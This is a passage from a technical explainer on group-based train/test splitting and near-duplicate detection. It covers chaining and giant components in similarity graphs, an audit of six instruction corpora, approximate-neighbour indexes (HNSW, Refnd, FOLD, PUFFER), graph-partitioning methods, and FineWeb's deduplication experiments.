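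The guarantee holds only if the program found every link. If it missed one, the two documents can end up on opposite sides of the split unless another chain of links joins them. An approximate nearest-neighbour index can miss links, so it can weaken the guarantee without any visible sign.

Links between similar files can also be missing because nobody checked for them. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a study of plagiarism detection, splits 6,791 pairs, each made up of a suspicious file and a possible source. One file can appear in several pairs, so the program uses union-find to group pairs that share a file, then assigns about 20% of the groups to the test set. An audit of 20 such splits found no file on both sides. But the program matches files by identifier, so two files with nearly the same text count as unrelated unless a chain of pairs joins them.

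Even a graph with no missing links protects only against the kind of similarity that defines its links. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) examined samples of about 50,000 protein interactions, linking proteins that interact or have similar sequences. Assigning whole components to training or test still left 30% of the test interactions with a near-duplicate in training, compared with 86% under a random split. Near-duplicates were judged by the three-dimensional shape of the place where the proteins touch. Grouping documents by word overlap could likewise leave paraphrases of training documents in the test set.

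### Chaining

A web page might list the nine latest headlines, dropping the oldest and adding a new one each hour. Consecutive versions share eight of their ten distinct headlines, so their Jaccard similarity, counted in headlines, is 0.8. After nine hours, the page has no headlines in common with the first version. At a threshold of 0.8, all the versions still form one component, however long the site runs.

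Statisticians call this grouping single-linkage clustering, which measures the similarity of two clusters by their two most similar members. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* explains that stopping the merging at a given similarity produces exactly the connected components of the threshold graph. It calls the growth of long, loose clusters chaining.

Chains occur among real near-duplicates. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes a check of about 10,000 duplicate pairs from ROMIP, a Russian collection of web pages. Joining the pairs into groups had produced four large false clusters of about 50 to 60 documents each. Many of the false pairs were pages with the same frame around different text.

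Cosine similarity can fall quickly along a chain. Take three vectors of length 1:

A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6), C = (0.28, 0.96)

The cosine of A and B is 0.8, and so is the cosine of B and C (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96). The cosine of A and C is only 0.28, but at a threshold of 0.8, all three belong to one component.

This is the lowest value possible. If a is the cosine between A and B, and b is the cosine between B and C, then, as Schubert (2021) showed in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*,

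cos(A, C) ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = b = 0.8, this gives 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The cosine can fall this low because the angles add up in the worst case. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37°, so two links can span 74° and three can span 111°, which is more than a right angle. The table gives the lowest possible cosine between the ends of a chain.

| Cosine of each link | Two links | Three links | Four links |
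|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.35 | −0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | −0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Real chains rarely reach this worst case, because each link would have to turn the embedding further in the same direction. If the changes are unrelated, the cosines roughly multiply, so two links at 0.8 give a cosine of about 0.64 between the ends of the chain. Ten links at 0.9 would still bring it down to about 0.35.

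Complete-link clustering prevents chains by requiring every pair in a group to be similar. In the example, it would group A with B and leave C alone, or group B with C and leave A alone. Either way, it separates a pair that meets the similarity threshold, and that pair can then cross the split. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) uses a version of union-find that guarantees a minimum similarity within each cluster of medical notes. However, some similar notes end up in different clusters, and the result depends on the order in which the program reads them. This trade-off suits thinning, where a long chain could lead to the deletion of unrelated documents, but in a split it gives up the guarantee that similar documents stay on the same side.

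### Giant components

Long chains need many links, and there is a point at which they suddenly become common. The standard model is a random graph, in which each pair of N documents has the same chance p of a link. When p rises above 1/N, a giant component appears, meaning one that holds a fixed share of all documents however large the collection is (*Network Analysis of Particles and Grains* (2017) gives this threshold). At that point the average document has about one link. If it has c links, the giant component's share S satisfies

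S = 1 − e^(−cS)

With c below 1, the only solution is zero. With c = 1.5, the share is 58%, and with c = 2, it is 80%.

False matches are the links most likely to be scattered in this way, and the harm each one does depends on how many others there are. In the earlier example of setting a threshold from labelled bands, a cutoff of 0.86 accepted 222,500 false pairs. That is an average of 0.15 false links per document in a collection of three million documents, but about 1.5 in a collection of 300,000. If the false links fell at random in the smaller collection, they alone would join more than half of its documents into one group.

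It also depends on the size of the collection, because each new document could link to any existing one. If one unrelated pair in a million passes the threshold, each document has an average of 0.1 false links in a collection of 100,000 and two in a collection of two million.

Oga and colleagues measured this growth on random samples of their molecules, always with the same threshold.

| Molecules | Share in the largest group |
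|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63.5% |
| 20,000 | 77.1% |
| 40,000 | 86.2% |
| 80,000 | 91.4% |
| 160,000 | 94.5% |
| 227,690 | 95.5% |

The threshold came from a benchmark with about 29,000 molecules. On the full library, the same rule leaves at most 4.5% for a test set, since the largest group cannot be split and has to go into training.

Molecules outside the largest group also tend to be heavier. One of them outweighs a molecule inside the group 88% of the time, where an unbiased split would give 50%. Oga and colleagues attribute this to the fixed limit on changes, which is stricter for large molecules than for small ones, so large molecules have fewer links. A rule that links texts within ten edits of each other would similarly tend to leave long documents for testing. A low score on such a test set could be due to the documents' length as much as their novelty.

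Giant components also form in other kinds of data. In *Lo-Hi*, Steshin (2023) linked molecules whose structural features had a Jaccard similarity above 0.4 and found 95% of them in one component. In *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification*, where a link means that one track samples another, one component contains 94,000 of 170,000 tracks. Much of it traces back to a few popular recordings, including a drum break that 2,000 tracks have sampled. Stock phrases can link many text documents in the same way.

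For text embeddings, the range of thresholds at which linked documents merge into one large group depends on the model. In *Weakly Supervised Adaptation of Scientific Embeddings for Exploratory Literature Mapping* (2026), a graph of scientific papers still has a large component at a cosine threshold of 0.94. With the model used in *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts* (2026), the threshold has to fall to 0.23 before all 7,532 documents are connected. The second figure is extreme because it is the threshold needed to link the most isolated document, and most of the collection will have merged at a much higher threshold.

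### Two kinds of link in six corpora

Zheng and Xu's August 2026 audit covers collections of instructions and similar texts in which small units are grouped into larger containers. In MyFixit, 235,549 repair steps belong to 18,995 guides. Human Know-How and OpenPI contain steps from WikiHow articles, WIQA has sentences from paragraphs that describe processes, and X-WLP has operations from laboratory protocols.

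The audit defines two kinds of link:

- A content link joins two units whose text is the same after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, or whose Jaccard similarity on three-word sequences reaches 0.85. Very short texts must match exactly.
- A container link joins every pair of units in the same guide, article, paragraph, document or protocol.

Both kinds of link are useful because a model can recall a repeated step from training, and other steps from the same guide can reveal the device, the tools and the author's habits. Zheng and Xu built the components for each kind of link alone and then for both together. The table gives the largest group's share of all units in each case. For the combined graph, it also gives the number of groups and the effective number of groups.

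| Corpus | Content links | Container links | Both | Groups (both) | Effective number (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial | 1.31% | 1.56% | 98.80% | 18 | 1.02 |
| MyFixit | 0.17% | 0.06% | 41.64% | 5,375 | 5.76 |
| Human Know-How | 0.79% | 0.26% | 13.76% | 8,550 | 52.2 |
| OpenPI | 1.93% | 0.15% | 10.57% | 683 | 74.5 |
| X-WLP | 0.54% | 0.92% | 10.45% | 180 | 49.3 |
| WIQA | 0.20% | 0.39% | 1.49% | 341 | 267.3 |

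A path through the combined graph can alternate between content links and container links. Suppose two repair guides both include the step "Disconnect the battery cable from the board." Content links alone would group only those two steps, but container links also connect each step to the rest of its guide, so all the steps in both guides end up in one group. A third guide that shares a different step with either guide joins the group too.

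The effective number of groups summarizes how evenly the units are spread. If p₁, p₂, … are the groups' shares of all units, it is

N_eff = 1 / Σ pⱼ²

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two units, drawn at random with replacement, come from the same group. Four equal groups give 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. Four groups with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give only 1.06, because nearly all the units are in one group. The result measures how freely a developer can divide a collection, which is different from the effective number of independent items in a finished test set.

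In Doc2Dial, the 17 groups outside the largest contain only about 380 passages in total, so a test set that satisfies both rules cannot be larger than that.

MyFixit is easier to split than its effective number of 5.76 suggests. That figure comes almost entirely from the one large group, which holds 41.64% of the steps (1/0.4164² is 5.77). The other 58% are in 5,374 smaller groups, so a developer could put the large group into training and still fill a 20% test set. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the test set, would not work with equal parts, because the large group is twice the size of a fifth. Even with a single split, the test set may be unrepresentative. Its guides would share no step with the large group, even indirectly, so they may be about unusual devices or have unusually original authors.

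Combining links does not always merge documents into one large group. WIQA has only 63 content links, which reduce its 379 paragraphs to 341 groups, and the largest group contains 1.49% of the units. The paragraphs repeat each other too little to form long chains of links.

Combining two kinds of link also produced the giant component in the database migration study. Zheng and Xu cite an earlier case from Guvenilir and Doğan (2023), *How to approach machine learning-based prediction of drug/compound–target interactions*. Guvenilir and Doğan linked similar proteins, similar compounds, and compounds with the proteins they act on. Nearly everything joined one component, and they had to discard some data to split the rest.

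### What the audit leaves open

Zheng and Xu say that the two collapses among six corpora do not show how common collapse is in general. They already knew about MyFixit when they chose the panel, and of the five other corpora they screened, only Doc2Dial also collapsed.

The count also depends on how collapse is defined. A corpus counts as collapsed if each kind of link alone passes at least three of four tests and the combined links fail at least three. Three of the tests cap the largest group's share of the units, at 1%, 20% and a third, and the fourth requires an effective number of groups of at least 30. The choice of definition makes little difference in this panel, because both collapsed corpora fail all four tests and the others fail only the 1% limit.

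Zheng and Xu expected the collapse to depend on bridges, which are content links between different containers. Doc2Dial has 405 bridges per container and MyFixit has 107, while no other corpus has more than 21. But the density of the combined graph, measured as the average number of links per unit, also separates the two collapsed corpora from the rest. The two measures rank all six corpora in the same order except for one swap between OpenPI and WIQA, so the panel cannot show which measure better predicts a collapse.

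Bridges must play some part, because container links never connect two containers, but it is uncertain whether counting bridges predicts the size of the largest group better than density does. A simple count can mislead. OpenPI has four bridges per article, more than enough for a giant component in a random graph, yet its largest group holds only 10.6% of the steps. One likely reason is that stock steps produce many redundant links. If 50 articles share one step, they have 1,225 links between them, but 49 would be enough to join them.

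The audit measures how far two rules restrict a split, but not how much leakage they prevent, because it did not build any splits or train any models. Some of the bridges may be stock phrases that would not help a model with a test item. The figures for Human Know-How are less certain because the program that read its text may have garbled some characters and because Zheng and Xu could not repeat the run.

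### Plotting the largest group before splitting

Before splitting the data, a developer can detect a giant component by plotting the largest group's share of the documents against the similarity threshold. A single run of union-find produces the whole curve if the program adds links from most to least similar and records the size of the largest group at each threshold.

The curve also needs a version for each set of link types. For content and container links together, the program first joins the units in each container and then adds the content links in order of similarity. In the example with eight documents, suppose F and G are from the same guide:

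| Threshold | Largest group, content links only | Largest group, with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 75% | 100% |

The guide makes no difference at 0.95 or 0.90. At 0.85, it joins the two remaining groups, and nothing is left to split.

Varying the threshold for content links alone can miss the large group that forms when container links are added, because almost any threshold will look safe. When Zheng and Xu relaxed MyFixit's content rule from exact matches to a Jaccard similarity of 0.50, the largest group grew from 0.17% to 0.70% of the steps. Adding container links at a threshold of 0.85 raised that share to 41.64%.

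The largest acceptable group size depends on the split. For a single training and test split, the largest group must fit into the training set, so if it holds a share g of the documents, the test set can hold at most 1 − g. For k equal folds, g can be at most 1/k. If the curve jumps just below some threshold, staying above the jump leaves room for a test set, but it allows less similar pairs to be split between training and test sets.

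If no reasonable threshold works, the developer must decide which links the test needs. A test of how well a model answers questions about new government documents needs the container links, since otherwise the model will have trained on parts of the same documents. The developer could then split Doc2Dial by document alone, which leaves 488 groups, and report how many test passages have a content match in training. The developer could also break up the giant group by deleting documents, which loses data, or by deleting links, which lets some similar pairs be split between training and test.

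The plot should use the whole collection, because a sample has fewer links per document and can look safe when the full graph is not. If the collection will grow, the developer can repeat the plot on random subsets of increasing size. If the curve is still climbing at full size, the next release will probably need a new rule, and scores on its test set will not be comparable with earlier scores.

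## Refnd: splitting with an approximate neighbour graph

Union-find needs the links between documents before it can group them, and finding those links by comparing every pair soon becomes too slow. A collection of one million documents has 500 billion pairs, and a collection of 100 million has 5 quadrillion. Silcock and colleagues' exact search of 10 million newspaper articles took about three hours on one GPU. At the same speed, a million articles would take two minutes and 100 million would take almost 13 days. CPUs are slower. In *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), comparing the MinHash signatures of three million web pages pair by pair took five days on a 32-core machine.

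A nearest-neighbour index skips most of these comparisons but misses some matches. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) used such an index to build the similarity graph for a group split, and added two repairs for graphs that merge into one large group. They tested the program on short proteins, so its value for text has to be inferred.

### How HNSW finds neighbours

Refnd uses an index called HNSW, which Malkov and Yashunin (2016) introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*. HNSW arranges the documents in layers, each a graph that links similar documents. The bottom layer contains every document, and a random draw decides how many higher layers each document also belongs to. With the recommended setting, on average one in M of a layer's documents also appears in the layer above, where M is the number of links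 a new document gets. With M = 16 and 100 million documents, the second layer has about 6 million documents, the third 390,000, and the seventh about six. The upper layers have so few documents that their links span long distances.

A search goes from the top layer to the bottom:

1. It starts at a fixed document in the top layer, compares the query with that document's neighbours, and moves to the most similar one. It repeats this until no neighbour is closer to the query than the current document.
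2. It drops to the next layer and continues from the same document. The links are shorter here, so the search closes in on the query.
3. In the bottom layer, it keeps a candidate list of the best documents found so far, up to a fixed length called ef. It takes the closest candidate whose neighbours it hasn't examined yet and compares the query with those neighbours. Better ones push the worst ones off the list.
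4. It stops when the closest unexamined candidate is farther from the query than everything on the list, and returns the best k documents.

To add a document, the program searches for it in the same way and links it to M of the candidates. To keep each step of the search short, the program caps the number of links per document, usually at 2M in the bottom layer, and removes some links from any document that exceeds the cap.

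If each search compared the query with 5,000 documents, 100 million searches would take 500 billion comparisons, a ten-thousandth of all pairs. Malkov and Yashunin found that the work per search grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, but they could confirm this only for data with few dimensions, and text embeddings have hundreds.

When HNSW adds a document, it goes through candidate neighbours from nearest to farthest and accepts a candidate only if that candidate is closer to the new document than to any neighbour already accepted. If it simply linked each document to its M nearest neighbours, 40 copies of an agency story could link only to each other, and a search from elsewhere might never reach them. The rule preserves paths between clusters but leaves out many links between true duplicates, so the index's own links are a poor substitute for the similarity graph.

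### The nearest k or everything above a threshold

HNSW returns a fixed number of neighbours, but deduplication needs every document above the similarity threshold, and the number of such documents varies enormously between queries. In *Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices*, Manohar, Kim and Blelloch (2025) ran 10,000 queries against 100 million image descriptors. Within the chosen distance, 9,413 queries had no match and 45 had more than 10,000. Searching for the nearest 100 wastes effort on the queries with no match and misses almost all the matches for those 45.

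A group split can tolerate many missing links, because a group stays whole as long as some chain of links connects all its pages. But retrieving a fixed number of neighbours, k, for each page can still cut a group in two. Suppose a template has two versions, each with six almost identical pages, and pages from different versions have a similarity of 0.9. If the program retrieves four neighbours per page, they all come from the same version as the page itself. At a threshold of 0.85, all twelve pages belong together, but the program finds two groups of six and may put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

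Manohar and colleagues tried two remedies. Doubling search doubles the list length and searches again whenever every result lies within the threshold. Greedy search starts from the matches already found and follows links to further matches, without limiting how many it finds. In most of their tests, these methods were five to ten times as fast as a plain search with a long list at the same recall.

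Greedy search can miss matches that are reachable only through documents outside the threshold. In *Work Sharing and Offloading for Efficient Approximate Threshold-based Vector Join*, Kim, Roth and colleagues (2026) let the search pass through such documents when a query lies far from the rest of the data, which raised recall by up to 43%. Manohar and colleagues also tested a rule that stops the search early when a query seems to have no match. The rule saves time on some collections, but it sometimes stops the search for a query that does have a match. For a split, the time saved is not worth the missed matches, because a document with a single duplicate looks much like a document with none.

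### What a missed link costs

Suppose a collection contains one million isolated pairs of duplicates, the search finds 95% of them, and 10% of the documents go into the test set. The program treats the documents in the 50,000 missed pairs as unrelated, so each lands in the test set independently with probability 0.1. The chance that a missed pair is split between the training and test sets is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so about 9,000 pairs are split.

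The test set contains about 200,000 documents from these pairs, so 4.5% of them have their duplicate in training. Under a random split it would be 90%. In general, if R is the recall and t is the test share, the leaked share of such test documents is

(1 − R)(1 − t)

To bring it below 0.1%, the search would have to find about 99.9% of the pairs.

Larger groups are less likely to be split by missed links. If three documents all match each other, any two of the three links are enough to keep them together. With a 95% chance of finding each link, the search finds at least two of them 99.3% of the time if the misses are independent. They may not be, since a document in a badly connected part of the index could lose all its links at once.

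Published recall figures can mislead here, because they usually give the share of the k nearest neighbours found, and most of those neighbours may not be duplicates. A developer can measure recall of duplicates by taking a random sample of documents and running an exact search of the whole collection for each. For 2,000 documents in a collection of 100 million, this takes 200 billion comparisons, fewer than an all-pairs search of one million documents. Searching for every document again in the finished index also helps, because while the index is being built, a search for a new document can return only earlier ones, so each pair has only one chance of being found.

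If the test set is small, an exact search can find the remaining leakage after the split. Comparing 10,000 test documents with 100 million training documents takes a trillion comparisons, or about four minutes at the speed of the newspaper search. The developer can then delete every training document that matches a test document.

### Hidden families

Lavertu and colleagues' two-stage model draws families independently, then draws several items from each. In this model, a family is a graph in which neighbours differ by a small change, such as a mutation in a protein. The dataset contains only some members of each family and does not record the links between them.

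Neighbours within a family tend to be similar, but distant relatives may have nothing obvious in common, so a chain of similar items can connect dissimilar members of the same family. For example, all versions of the news page that replaces one headline an hour belong to one family, even those with no headline in common. If the links recover the families correctly, assigning each connected component as a whole to either training or test ensures that every test item comes from a family with no members in the training set.

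The condition fails if a false link merges two families or a gap in the data divides one. For example, if an archive saved the news page only once a day, no two versions would be similar enough to link, so the split could put some in the training set and others in the evaluation set.

### Two changes to the index

Refnd's first change to standard HNSW is to keep a separate list of the links it computes while building the index. Standard HNSW discards links when a document reaches its cap, which is 32 in the bottom layer with Refnd's settings, so a protein with 200 close relatives would lose most of its links. Refnd still applies the cap when it searches, but it builds the similarity graph from the separate list.

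The second change is to the candidate list, which normally has a fixed length (128 in Refnd's settings). If an item had 500 matches, a list of that length would leave out at least 372 of them. Refnd never removes a candidate that lies within the threshold, so the list can grow past 128.

Lavertu and colleagues give the running time as n log n, but this second change could make large groups slow to process. The largest cluster in C4 had 250,933 pages. If each new page's list held all the earlier pages in the cluster, the program would make about 31 billion comparisons. Removing exact duplicates first would avoid some of these comparisons.

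### Dividing a group that is too large

When one component holds most of the data, Refnd can divide it using community detection, which finds sets of items with many links to each other and few to other items. Silcock and colleagues used the same technique to group their newspaper articles.

Refnd uses the Leiden algorithm, which guarantees connected communities. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) developed it in *From Louvain to Leiden* to correct a fault in the older Louvain method. In their tests, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected internally, and up to 16% were disconnected.

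Any link that the algorithm cuts may cross the split, so Refnd offers a second step that deletes each training item still linked to a test item. Deletion alone would also clean up a random split, but it would remove many more items. If a random split puts 10% of the data in the test set, a training item with ten links has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being linked to at least one test item. Splitting by community keeps most links on one side, so fewer items need to be deleted.

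The loss can still be considerable, although Lavertu and colleagues describe the number of deleted items as small. In their experiment, two rounds of splitting, one for the test set and one for the validation set, removed about a fifth of the data, leaving on average about 8,870 of the 11,059 items across the training, validation and test sets.

### The peptide experiment

The experiment used 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria or stop their growth. Half of them have 17 amino acids or fewer. The task was to predict how strongly each peptide acts against the bacterium *E. coli*. A pretrained protein model turned each peptide into an embedding. The two predictors, a linear regression and a small neural network, took these embeddings as input.

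Lavertu and colleagues compared a random split, a split by clusters from the standard protein tool MMseqs2, and Refnd's split with both repairs. MMseqs2 and Refnd both used a threshold of 50% sequence identity, the share of positions at which two aligned peptides agree. They cut the other training sets to the size of Refnd's and repeated the comparison with ten random seeds. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured activity on the test set.

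| Split | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The three splits ranked in the same order for every seed. The network's lead over the linear model shrank from 0.065 under the random split to 0.022 with MMseqs2, and disappeared with Refnd. A developer comparing the two models on the random split would have picked the network for an advantage that seems to depend on training on relatives of the test items.

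The scores rise with the similarity between test and training items. Under the random split, many test peptides had a training neighbour with well over 50% identity, and some had an almost exact copy. MMseqs2 reduced this overlap but left a substantial share of test peptides above the threshold. Refnd left only a few. It deletes every training item with a known link to the test set, so the index probably missed the links for these few peptides.

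MMseqs2 leaves more similar pairs in different clusters because it compares peptides with only one representative of each cluster. Two peptides can each match their own representative, fall into different clusters, and still be more than 50% identical to each other. *SpanSeq* (Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues, 2024) therefore rejects such clusters for splitting data, although they are adequate for thinning it.

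Lavertu and colleagues also grouped the test peptides from one random split by their similarity to the training set. The network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 peptides with a training neighbour of at least 80% identity, and 0.498 for the 231 with none above 50%. The second figure is close to the network's 0.505 under Refnd's split, which supports the view that Refnd's split measures performance on unfamiliar peptides. The linear model's corresponding figures differ more (0.448 and 0.516), but with 231 peptides the difference could be chance.

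The experiment does not show whether a lower score is more accurate, because it had no separate set of newly discovered peptides to test which split best predicts later performance. It was also too small to test the index at scale, because 11,059 peptides make only 61 million pairs, few enough to compare exactly. Lavertu and colleagues do not report their graph's recall.

It is unclear whether the results carry over to text. HNSW works on both text embeddings and proteins, and reprints and templates fit the idea of hidden families. However, a web page that quotes unrelated articles may belong to several families at once, and stock phrases link documents with no common origin. Communities in such a graph may be less distinct, and separating them may require more deletions.

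Lavertu and colleagues' advice on setting the threshold should transfer easily to documents. They recommend collecting data similar to what the model will process in use, measuring how similar each item is to its nearest training item, and choosing the threshold that gives the test set about the same range of similarities. The split would then be mild for a tool that will mostly process familiar templates and strict for one meant for new kinds of document.

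### Other ways to break up the graph

Three other methods, all from biology and chemistry, make different choices about what to give up.

*GraphPart* (Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues, 2023) merges linked items from most to least similar, as union-find can, but skips any merge that would make a group larger than one portion of the split. It then distributes the groups among the portions. If an item has more links to another portion than to its own, GraphPart moves it there. It then deletes the items with the most links to other portions, and repeats the moving and deleting until no links cross between portions. On two sets of RNA sequences, it kept over 95% of the data, while thinning to the same threshold removed most of it. At very low thresholds, GraphPart can delete whole portions. It also compares all pairs, and its largest test had about 30,000 proteins.

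Steshin, whose molecules nearly all fell into one component, looked for the smallest number of deletions that would separate training from test. Let y(v, train) be 1 if molecule v goes into training and 0 otherwise, and define y(v, test) in the same way. The program maximizes the sum of all these values, which is the number of molecules kept, subject to

y(u, train) + y(v, test) ≤ 1

whenever u and v are linked, in either order. Each molecule can be on only one side, and each side has a minimum size. Solving this exactly was too slow for 6,000 molecules, so Steshin first grouped similar molecules and treated each group as a single item. For a 90/10 split, the method deleted 1.5% of one dataset and 3.8% of another. Splitting by chemical structure and discarding the test molecules that were too close to training deleted 17.0% and 14.2%.

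*Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) describes a program that keeps all the items when each one is a single molecule. DataSAIL minimizes the total similarity between items on different sides of the split while respecting the planned sizes. Finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so the program clusters the items and optimizes the placement of the clusters. On two sets of molecules, its splits had less total similarity across the boundary than those of Steshin's method, though DataSAIL was designed to reduce this quantity. A low total can still include a few close copies, because one pair with a similarity of 0.95 adds less to it than 100 unrelated pairs at 0.01. For text, where a single copy can reveal a test item, a developer would still have to search for pairs above the threshold.

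### Text collections that keep growing

For text, the main evidence on such indexes comes from deduplication. A web corpus grows with each new crawl, and the deduplication program must check every new document against all those already accepted.

Bore and colleagues first tried standard HNSW on the MinHash signatures of three million web pages. At a Jaccard threshold of 0.7, it found 51% or 61% of the near-duplicates, depending on how it compared the signatures. IBM's Data Prep Kit, which uses ordinary MinHash with bands, found 92%. When they searched the HNSW index for each document they had just added, only 4% of the searches returned the document itself.

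The proposed explanation for HNSW's poor result is tied similarity scores. Most pairs of web pages share almost none of their MinHash values, so nearly every neighbour has the same low score, and the search has no basis for choosing which one to follow. Embeddings rarely produce exact ties, so the result doesn't show that HNSW would do as badly with them.

FOLD replaces each signature of 112 values with a row of 4,096 bits. Each value switches on one bit, and the similarity of two documents is the Jaccard similarity of their switched-on bits. Different values sometimes switch on the same bit, which breaks many of the ties. Recall rose sharply, though it is not obvious why this helps so much, since an accidental match doesn't indicate which document is closer. The table gives recall after 30 million documents, counting only duplicates that IBM's program also found.

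| Collection | Standard HNSW | FOLD |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Common Crawl | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| LM1B | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| RealNews | 0.82 | 0.94 |

FOLD's speed stayed roughly constant as the collections grew, ending at 220 to 551 documents a second. IBM's program slowed from 7,823 documents a second to 139 on LM1B.

The recall figures are probably somewhat too high, because the reference program also misses duplicates. If it finds 92% of them on Common Crawl, as it did in the smaller test, FOLD's true recall is between 0.89 and 0.97, depending on how many of the remaining 8% FOLD finds. At 0.89, 19,800 of the million pairs in the earlier example would be divided between the training and evaluation sets, instead of 9,000. FOLD also retrieves only four neighbours per document. That is often enough to decide whether to reject a new document, since one match is sufficient, but it can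 leave a similarity graph with missing edges.

Memory is another limit, because HNSW jumps around the graph and needs all of it loaded. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) built a standard HNSW index with FOLD's settings, since FOLD's code was not yet public. The index exceeded their 900 GiB memory limit at 449 million documents.

PUFFER uses MinHash bands and stores them on disk. It turns each band of a document's signature into a 64-bit number and keeps these numbers in sorted files. It looks up a new document's numbers in the files and rejects the document if any of them is already there. It occasionally merges files to have fewer to search. With 16 bands, each document takes up 128 bytes. PUFFER indexed a billion artificial documents in 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute signatures. A complete run on 2.5 billion real documents took about five hours on eight machines.

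PUFFER finds every match that the MinHash rule defines, apart from a negligible error when two different bands produce the same number. Some matches under the rule are false, because PUFFER doesn't check the actual similarity of documents that share a band.

Yang and colleagues leave out the step that joins matches into groups, since common boilerplate would link huge numbers of pages. The program can thin a collection by checking only whether each new document resembles an earlier one. To split by group, a developer would also have to record the matching pairs.

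Adding documents to a collection can also cause leakage in an existing split. A new document may resemble both a training document and a test document that had no connection before. Putting it in either set would leave near-duplicates on both sides of the split. Moving the older documents would change the test set and make earlier scores incomparable, so the simplest solution is to leave the new document out.

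## FineWeb: when removing more duplicates stops helping

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that removing more duplicates from a training set makes a better model. They had shared this assumption but gave it up after seeing the results. FineWeb is a public collection of English web text for training language models, built at Hugging Face. Its text comes from 96 snapshots of the web, taken from 2013 to 2024 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2007 and releases a new snapshot every month or two. Many pages appear in dozens of these snapshots because the crawler returns to the same sites.

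The experiments in this case all concern how many copies a model should train on. They give no reason to let copies of training documents into a test set.

### MinHash with 112 functions

Before deduplicating, Penedo and colleagues removed adult sites, pages not in English and pages that failed simple quality rules, which left about 36 trillion tokens. They then ran MinHash on five-word sequences, as Lee and colleagues had for C4, but with 112 hash functions instead of 9,000. With 14 bands of 8 values, two documents with Jaccard similarity s match with probability

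1 − (1 − s^8)^14

| Jaccard similarity | FineWeb's setting | 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

Both settings aim at documents that are about 75% similar, but FineWeb's has a less sharp cutoff. Penedo and colleagues accepted this because their setting saves a lot of computing and storage. They counted two documents as duplicates if they matched in any band, without then checking their actual similarity. They grouped the matching documents into connected components and kept one random document from each.

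FineWeb compared versions of its data by training models with 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their training text. It trained two models per version, on different random samples, and averaged their scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. The main deduplication runs used 350 billion tokens.

### All snapshots together or one at a time

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated the whole collection together, starting with the newest snapshot, from late 2023, and working back to 2013. From each snapshot they removed every document that matched another in the same snapshot or in a newer one. The oldest snapshots lost about 90% of their text, and the collection shrank to 4 trillion tokens.

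Models trained on the deduplicated text scored hardly better than models trained on text with all its duplicates, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier collection from the same source. Heavy deduplication alone does not explain the gap, because RefinedWeb was heavily deduplicated too. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes MinHash with 9,000 hash functions, followed by the removal of exact repeated passages.

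Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked much better, although it left five times as much text. Penedo and colleagues then tried four milder ways of removing repetition across snapshots, but all four lowered the scores again.

| Version | Tokens left | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 36 trillion | baseline |
| Across all snapshots | 4 trillion | hardly above the baseline |
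| Within each snapshot | 20 trillion | level with RefinedWeb |
| Within each, then one page per web address | 5.6 trillion | worse than within each alone |
| Within each, then one copy of each line | 4.4 trillion | worse |
| The same for lines of ten words or more, without documents left very short | 2.9 trillion | worse |
| Within each, then one copy of each three-line passage | 3.7 trillion | worse |

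### What was left of 2013

To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplication across snapshots had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens. They then trained one model on the kept text and another on the deduplicated removed text. Each model was trained on 28 billion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer account of the project.

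The model trained on the removed text scored higher than the one trained on the kept text. When the researchers read samples, they found that the kept text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

Leaked benchmark files can't explain this result, because the snapshot is several years older than all eight benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks draw on older material, such as school exams, so leakage could still have had a small effect.

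Deduplication across snapshots kept a version of each removed document, mostly in a newer snapshot, but it changed the proportions of the collection. Suppose 1,000 good pages each appear in 20 snapshots and 10,000 poor pages each appear in one. Deduplication within snapshots leaves 20,000 copies of good pages and 10,000 poor pages, so a third of the collection is poor. Deduplication across snapshots leaves 1,000 good pages and the same 10,000 poor ones, so 91% of the collection is poor.

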